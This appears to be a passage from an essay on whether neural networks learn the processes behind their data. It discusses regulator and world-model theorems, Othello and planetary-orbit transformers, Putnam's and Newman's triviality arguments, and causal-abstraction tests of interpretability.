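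A description can also be true of one network without being true of others. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had a circle on which 0 and 1 were 17 places apart. Another run might use different circles, but the description of the first network would still be correct. We need to know which circles that network uses if we want to repair it or predict its mistakes. For explaining how networks in general learn to add, the fact that they use circles at all is more useful.

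## Whether accurate prediction shows that the process was learned

Retraining can show which features many networks share, but these features may still match nothing in the target process. If we could prove that success at certain tasks requires a model of the process, we could infer that any network that succeeds at them has such a model, whatever its weights look like.

### A heater that models the weather

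The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that anything that controls a system well has to model it. They thought this would apply to the brain, which regulates the body for survival.

In their setup, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds if the outcome is as predictable as possible, meaning its entropy is as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose cold and mild days are equally common, and a room's temperature depends on the day and on a heater.

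| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20°C | 10°C |
| Mild day | 30°C | 20°C |

A regulator that turns the heater on for cold days and off for mild ones keeps the room at 20°C, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. If a regulator sometimes left the heater off on cold days, the temperature would vary, and favouring one response would make the temperature more predictable. If two responses led to the same outcome, the regulator could drop one and become simpler. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model in the sense that its response depends only on the state.

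The standard objection is that a rule can fit this description even if it ignores the state. If the room were so well insulated that it stayed at 20°C in all weather, a heater that never came on would be a perfect regulator, and so a "model" of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says Conant and Ashby's paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper." Conant and Ashby noted that people define "model" in so many ways that one could make almost any claim seem true by adjusting the definition.

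A more recent theorem has a similar weakness. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having and updating beliefs about its environment. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

Wentworth's repaired version is closer to neural networks. In it, a system must compress some data into a memory before its task is known. If the memory allows the best possible performance on a varied enough range of tasks, and holds nothing superfluous, it must contain exactly the information about the world that the data provide. In a summary in the discussion of Wentworth's post, the data are the training data and the memory is the weights.

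How much information the weights must contain depends heavily on the range of tasks. Suppose someone studies a map and makes notes before it is taken away. If the only question will be which city is furthest north, one name is enough. If someone may ask for the distance between any two cities, the notes have to fix the whole layout, apart from rotations and reflections. Either a list of distances or a list of coordinates would do this. Similarly, the theorem concerns how much information the weights contain, not whether their structure resembles the world. Real training also falls short of the best possible performance.

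### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

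The agent must also be competent. For every goal with up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an investigator can then work out approximately how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other. They call these probabilities a world model.

Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 70% of the time. The investigator asks it to pull the lever ten times, closing the door after each success, and to make the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The two goals require different first actions, so the robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen.

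| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot switches goals at r = 7. It would do this only if the door's chance of opening were between about 0.645 and 0.741, so the investigator can estimate the probability without seeing the door. With 100 pulls, the switch comes at 70 and the range narrows to about 0.694 to 0.704. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole world model.

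An imperfect robot reveals less. If δ is 0.5, it may choose either goal at r = 6 or r = 7, since the worse choice still succeeds more than half as often as the better one. In general, if P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P is 0.7 and the agent has no shortfall on goals of up to 100 steps, the maximum error is about 0.065. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as the best agent would, the maximum rises to 0.092, but it falls to 0.029 if the agent maintains that relative success rate on goals of 1,000 steps. The bound is less useful for rare events. When P is 0.001, the bound allows an error of 0.0045, over four times P, even for a perfect agent with 100-step goals.

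The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To open the door in one step, the robot only has to pick the action most likely to open it, without estimating how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

They also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

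This is a much better argument than Conant and Ashby's, because a constant response would not meet its conditions. But it supports only the weakest claim about weights. The investigator recovers the world model from behaviour, so all weight settings that produce the same behaviour give the same model. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also meet the conditions. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan.

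The assumption that the agent sees everything also excludes the hardest cases, such as the decay example, where the dispute between independent decay and conversion arose because the detector measured only a total. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of the environment. Still, no version could distinguish between two processes that would produce the same observations whatever the agent did.

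### How an Othello network keeps track of the board

Researchers can look for a model directly by examining a network's internals. Many have done this with networks that play Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of the player's colour, and every move must flip at least one disc.

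*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello games, without telling it the rules or how the board was laid out. The network learned to predict legal moves with over 99% accuracy, although there are far too many possible games to memorise.

The researchers then trained probes that could predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that they checked these probes by altering the activations to match a different board. These changes altered the predicted moves, which is strong evidence that the network uses this information about the board.

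The original probes were nonlinear. Linear probes had failed because investigators trained them to label each square "black", "white" or "empty". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes succeed with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Suppose the network stores 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. To get the colour, a probe has to multiply this number by 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a linear probe can't multiply two activations.

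The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

It is less clear how these networks update the board after each move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first working out the current board and then using it to find the legal moves. But the first step could involve one general rule for flipping discs or many local ones. A local rule might be that if the opponent has just played on C4, and D4 holds my disc and E4 the opponent's, then D4 now belongs to the opponent. The same pattern one row down would need another rule.

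Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite evidence from 2024 that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics" of this kind. That evidence doesn't exclude a general rule alongside the local ones. If the network has only local rules, its activations still correspond to the real board, but the way it updates them doesn't correspond to the game's rule. We would also expect mistakes on arrangements that were rare in training, such as a long line of discs that all flip at once.

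### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Vafa and colleagues' main example is a transformer with 109 million weights that predicts the movements of planets. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets would not move.

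Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

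They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because it had to infer the masses from the orbits, and a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by revealing two of the forces in each test system. In the test on our own solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter, and the network still did badly.

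The five formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws. A program that searches for formulas will always return one, and if the predictions are poor, it may be fitting different errors in each sample.

### Testing how a network fills the gaps

The force test depends on one quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data allow several. If a network has learned a process, it should tend to fill gaps in new data in ways that fit the states of that process.

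One example is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

1. Train a network to predict the walker's next move.
2. Assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and make a small dataset of 100 move sequences, each with the label of its final position.
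3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, and record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 100 different datasets, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. Check whether sequences that end in the same position consistently get the same label, and whether those that end in different positions often get different ones.

The last step gives two scores, one for respecting the states and one for distinguishing them. A perfect network scores 1 on both, and an uninformative one scores 0. For Othello, each state is a whole board. The networks called "untrained" below skipped step 1 and started from random weights.

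| Task | Network | Respects states | Distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line | Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line | Trained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello | Untrained transformer | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Trained transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained networks made legal predictions every time on the line and over 99% of the time in Othello, yet most of their scores were well below 1. The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored higher on the line than the transformer. In Othello, learning to predict moves barely changed the transformer's first score and lowered its second.

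Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the lower score. Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and the transformer was worse at telling these boards apart (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.62). Its training rewarded only correct move predictions, so distinguishing boards with the same legal moves was less useful.

These scores don't contradict the earlier Othello experiments. The board can be represented in the activations, and the network can use it to predict moves, even if fine-tuning on a new task doesn't use it. Other results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that the trained transformer had useful information about the board. When they fine-tuned transformers to say which colour had more discs, the trained one was 95.6% accurate and the untrained one 75.4%.

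For the orbit network, the states consist of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are numbers calculated from them. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. This would be hard to explain if the network had organised its predictions around the quantities in Newton's laws.

### What Kepler's orbits leave out

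In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later derived these ellipses from the force of gravity and general laws of motion. For one light planet and one star, the two accounts give the same positions at all times.

Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's account therefore fits their training data as well as Newton's does. A network could learn to fit ellipses and predict every position correctly without using forces.

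The two accounts make different predictions when something changes the orbit. Suppose a spacecraft circles the sun at the Earth's distance, which is 1 astronomical unit (AU), and briefly fires its engine to go 10% faster. With Newton's laws, we can calculate the new orbit from the position and velocity just after the burn. It reaches about 1.53 AU from the sun and takes about 1.42 years. But if we fit a curve to the last hundred positions, nearly all from before the burn, we will predict that the spacecraft keeps circling at 1 AU.

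Newton's laws and Kepler's rule relating distance to time also give different predictions for planets around other stars. Newton's laws predict that a planet 1 AU from a star twice as heavy as the sun completes an orbit in about 0.71 years. Kepler's rule doesn't include the star's mass, so someone who had calibrated it on our solar system would predict a full year.

### Changing the input and finding ellipses or forces

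*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, argues that the original network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and treated every bin as a separate token. The network began with unrelated random embeddings for neighbouring bins, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

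Liu and colleagues found that the original network's embeddings captured the true coordinates only roughly. The best linear probe explained about 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. A network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance if its distances are this unreliable. Using fewer bins helped, and using the coordinates themselves instead of bins avoided the problem.

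Continuous coordinates caused a different problem. Each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors accumulated until some planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than networks with bins at every dataset size they tried.

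But these networks still didn't use Newton's approach when they could see many past positions. To change this, Liu and colleagues reduced the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. For short time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × (time step)²,

so two positions are enough if we can calculate the force. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each quantity linear probes could explain.

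| Context length | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 positions | 90% | 99.8% |

The network with the long context seems to fit an ellipse, and the one with the short context seems to calculate a force. The ellipse network predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. So if we had judged them by their predictions alone, we would have chosen the network whose method was less like Newton's.

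The short context is a restriction of the kind Kieval recommends, but a very general one. It builds in the assumption that the next position depends only on the recent past, but nothing about gravity. This suggests that Vafa and colleagues' result depends heavily on their setup and doesn't show that transformers can't learn forces.

Some of the new result may also follow from the setup. Rearranging the equation gives the force on a planet of known mass as a linear function of its previous, current and next positions. A network that receives the first two and predicts the third may have all three in its activations, so a linear probe could find the force's horizontal and vertical parts almost automatically. The probes also recovered the force's strength, which is more convincing because strength isn't a linear function of the positions.

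Liu and colleagues also knew which quantities to look for. They point out that their network doesn't output Newton's equations, and that discovering an unknown law would require a further method to find the relevant quantities and extract a formula. Their simulations were also simpler than the original ones, with one time interval between positions instead of two.

### Separating a process from its outputs

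Testing a network on new tasks can show whether it learned a process or only the outputs, because a network that learned only the outputs is unlikely to do well on a different task. The new task should depend on the process without resembling the old one, as predicting forces does. Comparing the result with an untrained network's also helps, since an easy task might need no prior knowledge. In Othello, this comparison showed that the transformer had learned something about the board during training, even though its probe scores were low.

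Failure at a new task is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 the positions of planets and a few force values, not labelled as forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so the failure suggests that they didn't detect that the law applied, rather than that they had never learned it. Newer models might do better.

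Intervening on internal states can also help, if we check that the effect is the one the process would produce. If we add a disc to an Othello network's internal board, the network should treat as legal exactly the moves that would be legal on a real board with that disc added. In Liu and colleagues' short-context network, the equation above implies that doubling the internal value of the force should shift the next position by the original (force / mass) × (time step)². With a force and mass of 1 and a time step of 0.2, in the units of their simulation, that is 0.04. A random shift would suggest that the probe had found something the network doesn't use as a force.

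Richens and colleagues think this kind of evidence risks being circular, because a network that responds consistently to interventions must already have a causal model. But an investigator doesn't have to assume that the responses will be consistent. The Othello experiments were informative because the responses could have been inconsistent. Even with such experiments, as Kieval argues, we need separate evidence that the world works as the network does.

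Predictions outside the training range can provide some of that evidence. Suppose all the training orbits were circles at 1 AU. A force proportional to 1/r² and one proportional to 1/r could fit them equally well, if both had the right strength at that distance. At 2 AU the first force would be half as strong as the second, so a planet in a circular orbit there would move about 71% as fast under the first as under the second. A single observation there would rule out at least one of the two laws.

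Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would predict unfamiliar orbits better than one that fits ellipses. Testing this requires cases that are new to the network but that its input format can express. Vafa and colleagues' bins stop at 50 AU from the star in each direction, so their network cannot be given the position of a planet at 60 AU along either axis. Failure there would result from the input format and would not show whether the network had learned to calculate forces.

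## Whether many explanations fit the same network

Liu and colleagues found forces in one network's activations and ellipses in another's, but they knew beforehand which quantities to look for. Someone looking for other quantities might have found those too. If an investigator with enough freedom can find almost anything in a network, finding a particular quantity is only weak evidence that the network represents it.

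### The case that every reading depends on an interpreter

A person has to decide what a network's inputs and outputs stand for. For example, the eight weights fit both a radioactive sample and a pair of leaking tanks. The person also decides what counts as a part of the network (a unit, a fan-in, or a direction in activation space) and how closely the parts have to match the process. These choices affect how the network is interpreted, and the weights don't determine them.

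Even people who think networks have a real internal organisation accept much of this. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that trained networks contain structure for researchers to uncover, but that the best explanation of a network depends on who wants it. People start from different assumptions. For example, researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, have already assumed that features add linearly and that few are active at once. People also have different purposes. An engineer who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher explanation than one who has to guarantee its safety.

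All this supports a modest kind of relativity. "Growth rises with light" and "growth rises by 2 cm per hour up to three hours, then by 0.5 cm" are both true of the seedling network, and which is more useful depends on the reader's needs. "Growth falls with light" is false of it regardless of those needs. A radical relativist goes further and says that if we can choose any mapping, we can make any claim about a network's internal structure true. Two arguments from before the deep learning era support this view.

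### Newman on pure structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts but not what the parts or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge. In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation, so we can impose any pattern we like on a large enough collection of things.

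Suppose a circular railway runs from station A to B, C, D and back to A, and someone claims that a relation with the same structure holds among a network's four hidden units. To make this true, we only have to number the units and pick out the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1). We could do the same with any four objects, so we learn from the claim only that there are four units.

Structural correspondence is open to this objection unless we say which relations have to match. O'Brien and Opie matched "has a larger weight than" with "reflects more light than", and the network's wiring determined which weight went with which wavelength. A claim like this can be false, because weights in a random order would match the order of the reflectances only one time in six with three wavelengths, and almost never with 61. If O'Brien and Opie had been free to choose the pairing, any set of distinct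 weights would have matched.

### A cup of tea as a traffic light

Hilary Putnam made a related argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a British traffic light is an automaton that cycles through four states (red, red and amber together, green, amber). By Putnam's argument, a cooling cup of tea implements the same automaton.

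| Minute | Temperature of the tea | State of the "light" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80°C | Red |
| 1 | 76°C | Red and amber |
| 2 | 72°C | Green |
| 3 | 68°C | Amber |
| 4 | 65°C | Red |
| 5 | 62°C | Red and amber |
| 6 | 59°C | Green |
| 7 | 56°C | Amber |

If "red" means that the tea is at 80°C or 65°C, and the other states are defined in the same way, then over these eight minutes the tea always goes from "red" to "red and amber", then to "green", and so on. This method requires only that a system never return to an earlier condition, and Putnam argued that this is true of any system exposed to outside influences.

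Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs was weaker. A physical system has to produce the right outputs before we can say that it implements one. But once it does, he thought, we can assign it whatever internal states we like.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. To implement an automaton, a system would also have to respond correctly if it had received other inputs or been in other states. Suppose the traffic light has a button that turns it red from any state, and adding cold milk to the tea counts as pressing it. If the milk cools the tea by 7°C, adding it at 72°C, which is green, takes the tea to 65°C, which is red. But adding it at 59°C, which is also green, takes the tea to 52°C, which the mapping doesn't assign to any state. We could add 52°C to the definition of red, but each new case might require another change.

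Chalmers recognised that this requirement isn't enough. If a system keeps a distinct record of everything that has happened to it, we can match each record to the state the automaton would have reached. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

One could object to the definition of "red" by drawing on David Lewis's work from the early 1980s. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that things which share a natural property genuinely resemble each other. Tea at 80°C and tea at 65°C share no natural property that tea at 76°C lacks. Lewis used this idea against another of Putnam's arguments, about what fixes the meanings of words, and it also answers Newman. The pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1) would form a more natural relation if the first unit in each pair fed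 the second than if someone had just listed them.

This is hard to apply to networks because there is no agreed list of their natural properties. Physicists can point to mass and charge. For networks, the candidates include the activations of single units, directions in activation space and distances between activations, and each has supporters.

### Swapping one internal state

Causal abstraction is a modern test in the spirit of Chalmers's reply. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it to say what it would take for a network to implement an algorithm. An investigator proposes an algorithm with named internal variables and an alignment map that pairs each variable with part of the network's internal state. She then runs the network on one input, copies the part of the state paired with one variable, and inserts it into a run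 on another input. If the algorithm is right, the network's output should change exactly as it would in the algorithm if the same variable were swapped.

The network below, a simplified version of one by Geiger and colleagues, solves a task with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" if the first two inputs match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches.

```
unit 1 = max(0, x₁ − x₂)      unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
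unit 3 = max(0, x₃ − x₄)      unit 4 = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

unit 5 = max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 − unit 4)
unit 6 = max(0, unit 3 + unit 4 − unit 1 − unit 2)

output = unit 5 + unit 6      (0 means yes, 1 means no)
```

At least two algorithms give the right answer for all 16 inputs. The "neighbours" algorithm compares x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, and outputs "yes" if the two comparisons have the same result. The "crossed" algorithm does the same with x₁ and x₃, and with x₂ and x₄. Both output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so their outputs always match.

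Suppose that units 1 and 2 hold the result of the first comparison. One swap then separates the two algorithms.

1. Run the network on (1, 0, 0, 0) and save units 1 and 2, which are 1 and 0.
2. Run it on (1, 1, 0, 0), where units 1 to 4 are all 0, but replace units 1 and 2 with the saved values.
3. Let the network finish. Unit 5 is now 1 and unit 6 is 0, so the output is 1, or "no".

The neighbours algorithm predicts this because its first comparison, from the saved run, is "different" and its second, from the current run, is "same". The crossed algorithm predicts "yes" because x₁ and x₃ differ in the saved run and x₂ and x₄ differ in the current one.

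The crossed algorithm would still fail if other units were chosen. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave every hidden unit at 0, although x₁ matches x₃ only in the first. The hidden units therefore lack information that the crossed algorithm needs. This shows that swapping can rule out an explanation that fits all of a network's behaviour.

In practice, researchers make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps whose result the algorithm predicts correctly.

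### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like this select a single explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, this time on inputs of 0 and 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They chose a network this small so they could try every possible circuit instead of a sample.

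They tested two common strategies. The first looks for a circuit that still gives the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, then labels each of its units with a logical operation such as AND or OR. Each unit's label must follow from the labels of the units that feed it. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for groups of units that pass every swap.

With the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in all. For the second, they tried only two algorithms. Both fitted, with 159 perfect alignments between them.

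Some of this ambiguity arises from the choice of where to divide false from true. A unit that adds the two inputs has the value 0 if both are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. With a threshold of 0.5 the unit computes OR, and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes AND. Requiring consistency excludes some of these choices, but evidently not enough to remove the ambiguity.

Having several circuits is not always so troubling. Suppose a network computes

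output = ½ × (unit 1 − 2 × unit 2) + ½ × (unit 3 + unit 4),

where unit 1 is x + y, unit 2 is max(0, x + y − 1), unit 3 is max(0, x − y) and unit 4 is max(0, y − x). Each half is 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. If any output above 0.25 counts as true, we can delete either half and still get XOR. One half computes "at least one but not both", and the other computes "x without y, or y without x". By the definition that Méloux and colleagues use, these are incompatible explanations, but the network does both things. A full account would mention both halves, and neither circuit is a mistake unless someone says that it is the only one.

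The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training one network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer competing explanations.

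Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 circuits there. This is suggestive, but such small layers in a digit classifier are very different from a language model.

### A map that does the algorithm's work

The alignments in the last example were simple, since each one grouped some units and divided their possible values into "true" and "false". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows the alignment map to be as complicated as we like, provided that it is reversible. The paper proves that under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs it.

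- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as it is with strings of text, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs always leave different states in every layer.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

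The crossed algorithm did not fit the six-unit network because that network breaks the second assumption. Suppose another network for the same task has a layer whose state is different for each of the 16 inputs. An investigator can make the crossed algorithm fit this network by rewriting the layer's state as two codes, each of which identifies the whole input, and declaring that the first code holds the comparison of x₁ with x₃.

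1. In an ordinary run, both codes identify the same input. Her map turns them back into the layer's original state, so the network behaves as usual.
2. If she swaps the first code, it might identify (1, 0, 0, 0) while the second identifies (1, 1, 0, 0). This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so she is free to turn it into any state that the network doesn't otherwise use.
3. The crossed algorithm predicts "yes" for this swap, so she chooses an unused state for which the rest of the network answers "yes".

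If she does this for every combination, all the swaps will match the crossed algorithm. She could have made them match the neighbours algorithm just as easily, because all the comparing happens in her map and the network's later layers only turn the state she has chosen into an answer.

The theorem closely resembles Putnam's claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs can also be described as having an automaton's internal states. Geiger and colleagues also treat it as a stronger version of the older arguments. It is stronger because the investigator's map meets a version of Chalmers's requirement. The map gives the right result even for combinations of states that never occur in an ordinary run, at least when each swapped value comes from a real input or an earlier swap.

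The second assumption is less demanding than it may seem, because a layer's states for different inputs need to differ only slightly. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets it, if we ignore how computers round numbers.

### Matching an algorithm to untrained models

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible networks to serve as maps and tested them on Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi. The algorithm chooses the answer using one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse.

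The maps matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million weights. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage. Anyone who saw only the swap score would have concluded that the model used the algorithm from the start.

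The maps had limits. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a small network that solved the task of comparing two pairs, where each item was a list of four numbers. One algorithm they tried to match to it stores the whole first item before comparing anything. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, even the complicated map matched this algorithm only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. When trained on 1,000 swaps, it matched over 99% of those same swaps. The map could apparently memorise a small set but could not carry out the theorem's construction on a large one.

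### Keeping the maps simple

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the proof's construction, which handles combinations of codes case by case. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which no grouping of individual units fitted the neighbours algorithm, but a rotation of the activation space did.

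One reason to prefer linear maps, whatever results they give, is that each unit in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. The next layer may not be able to use information that takes an eight-layer network to extract. This gives some content to Lewis's idea of naturalness, because it connects a layer's natural properties to what the rest of the network can respond to.

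But some networks store information in nonlinear ways. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence as the vector's length, so the whole sequence was a sum of vectors of very different lengths. An investigator who allowed only linear maps could miss this. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes predicted the results of swaps more accurately than the model performed the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

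A linear map can also fit two rival accounts of a process to one network. In the original decay network, the units are 0.9 and 0.5 at hour one. On the conversion account, the second unit is the amount of the parent substance, and the difference between the units, 0.4, is the amount of the daughter. To remove the parent but keep the daughter, we set the units to 0.4 and 0. The next outputs are 0.4 and 0.36, as the conversion account predicts. The account of two independent substances passes the same kind of test if we change one unit at a time.

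The two accounts don't conflict as descriptions of the network, because they are the same calculation in different coordinates. They conflict only as claims about what is happening in the sample, and the chemist's experiment on the sample can decide between those claims. Allowing only linear maps removes matches that exist only because the map is complicated, but it can't remove rival accounts like these.

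A more flexible policy is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity, much as one might prefer short descriptions when dividing up weights. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient for the largest Pythia model as it trained. Nonlinear maps of one or two layers fit perfectly by the end of training but not early on. This change is evidence that training organised the information, whereas the eight-layer map's perfect score was not.

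Nobody knows how much accuracy an extra layer must add to justify a more complex map, for example when a one-layer map predicts 90% of swaps and a four-layer map predicts 99%. Researchers who train probes argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments on very small networks, and they ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit.

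### Trying the map on new inputs

A fixed map that only memorised the right result for each swap should fail on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. It had earlier succeeded on new sentences that used the names from training. A test for memorisation therefore needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in some way the algorithm treats as irrelevant, and an ordinary test set may not differ enough.

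In their defence of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm if any reversible map makes the swaps work, even a very strange one. They regard this as a minimal notion of implementation, which guarantees that someone with the map could control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think some true claims of this kind explain little. We usually want to know what a system will do in situations we haven't tried, or after more training, and a map can help with this only if it follows how the system works.

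They imagine a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she uses the neighbours algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to make this judgment about a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If she fails, her internal state for "these two match" applied only to faces. We can test a network the same way, but we have to keep the old map. If every new kind of input needs a newly trained map, we haven't found one algorithm that covers them all.

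The defence is consistent, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than most readers would expect. In the construction above, the investigator controls the network by choosing a state that leads to the answer she wants, and she could do this without understanding anything about how the network normally finds its answers.

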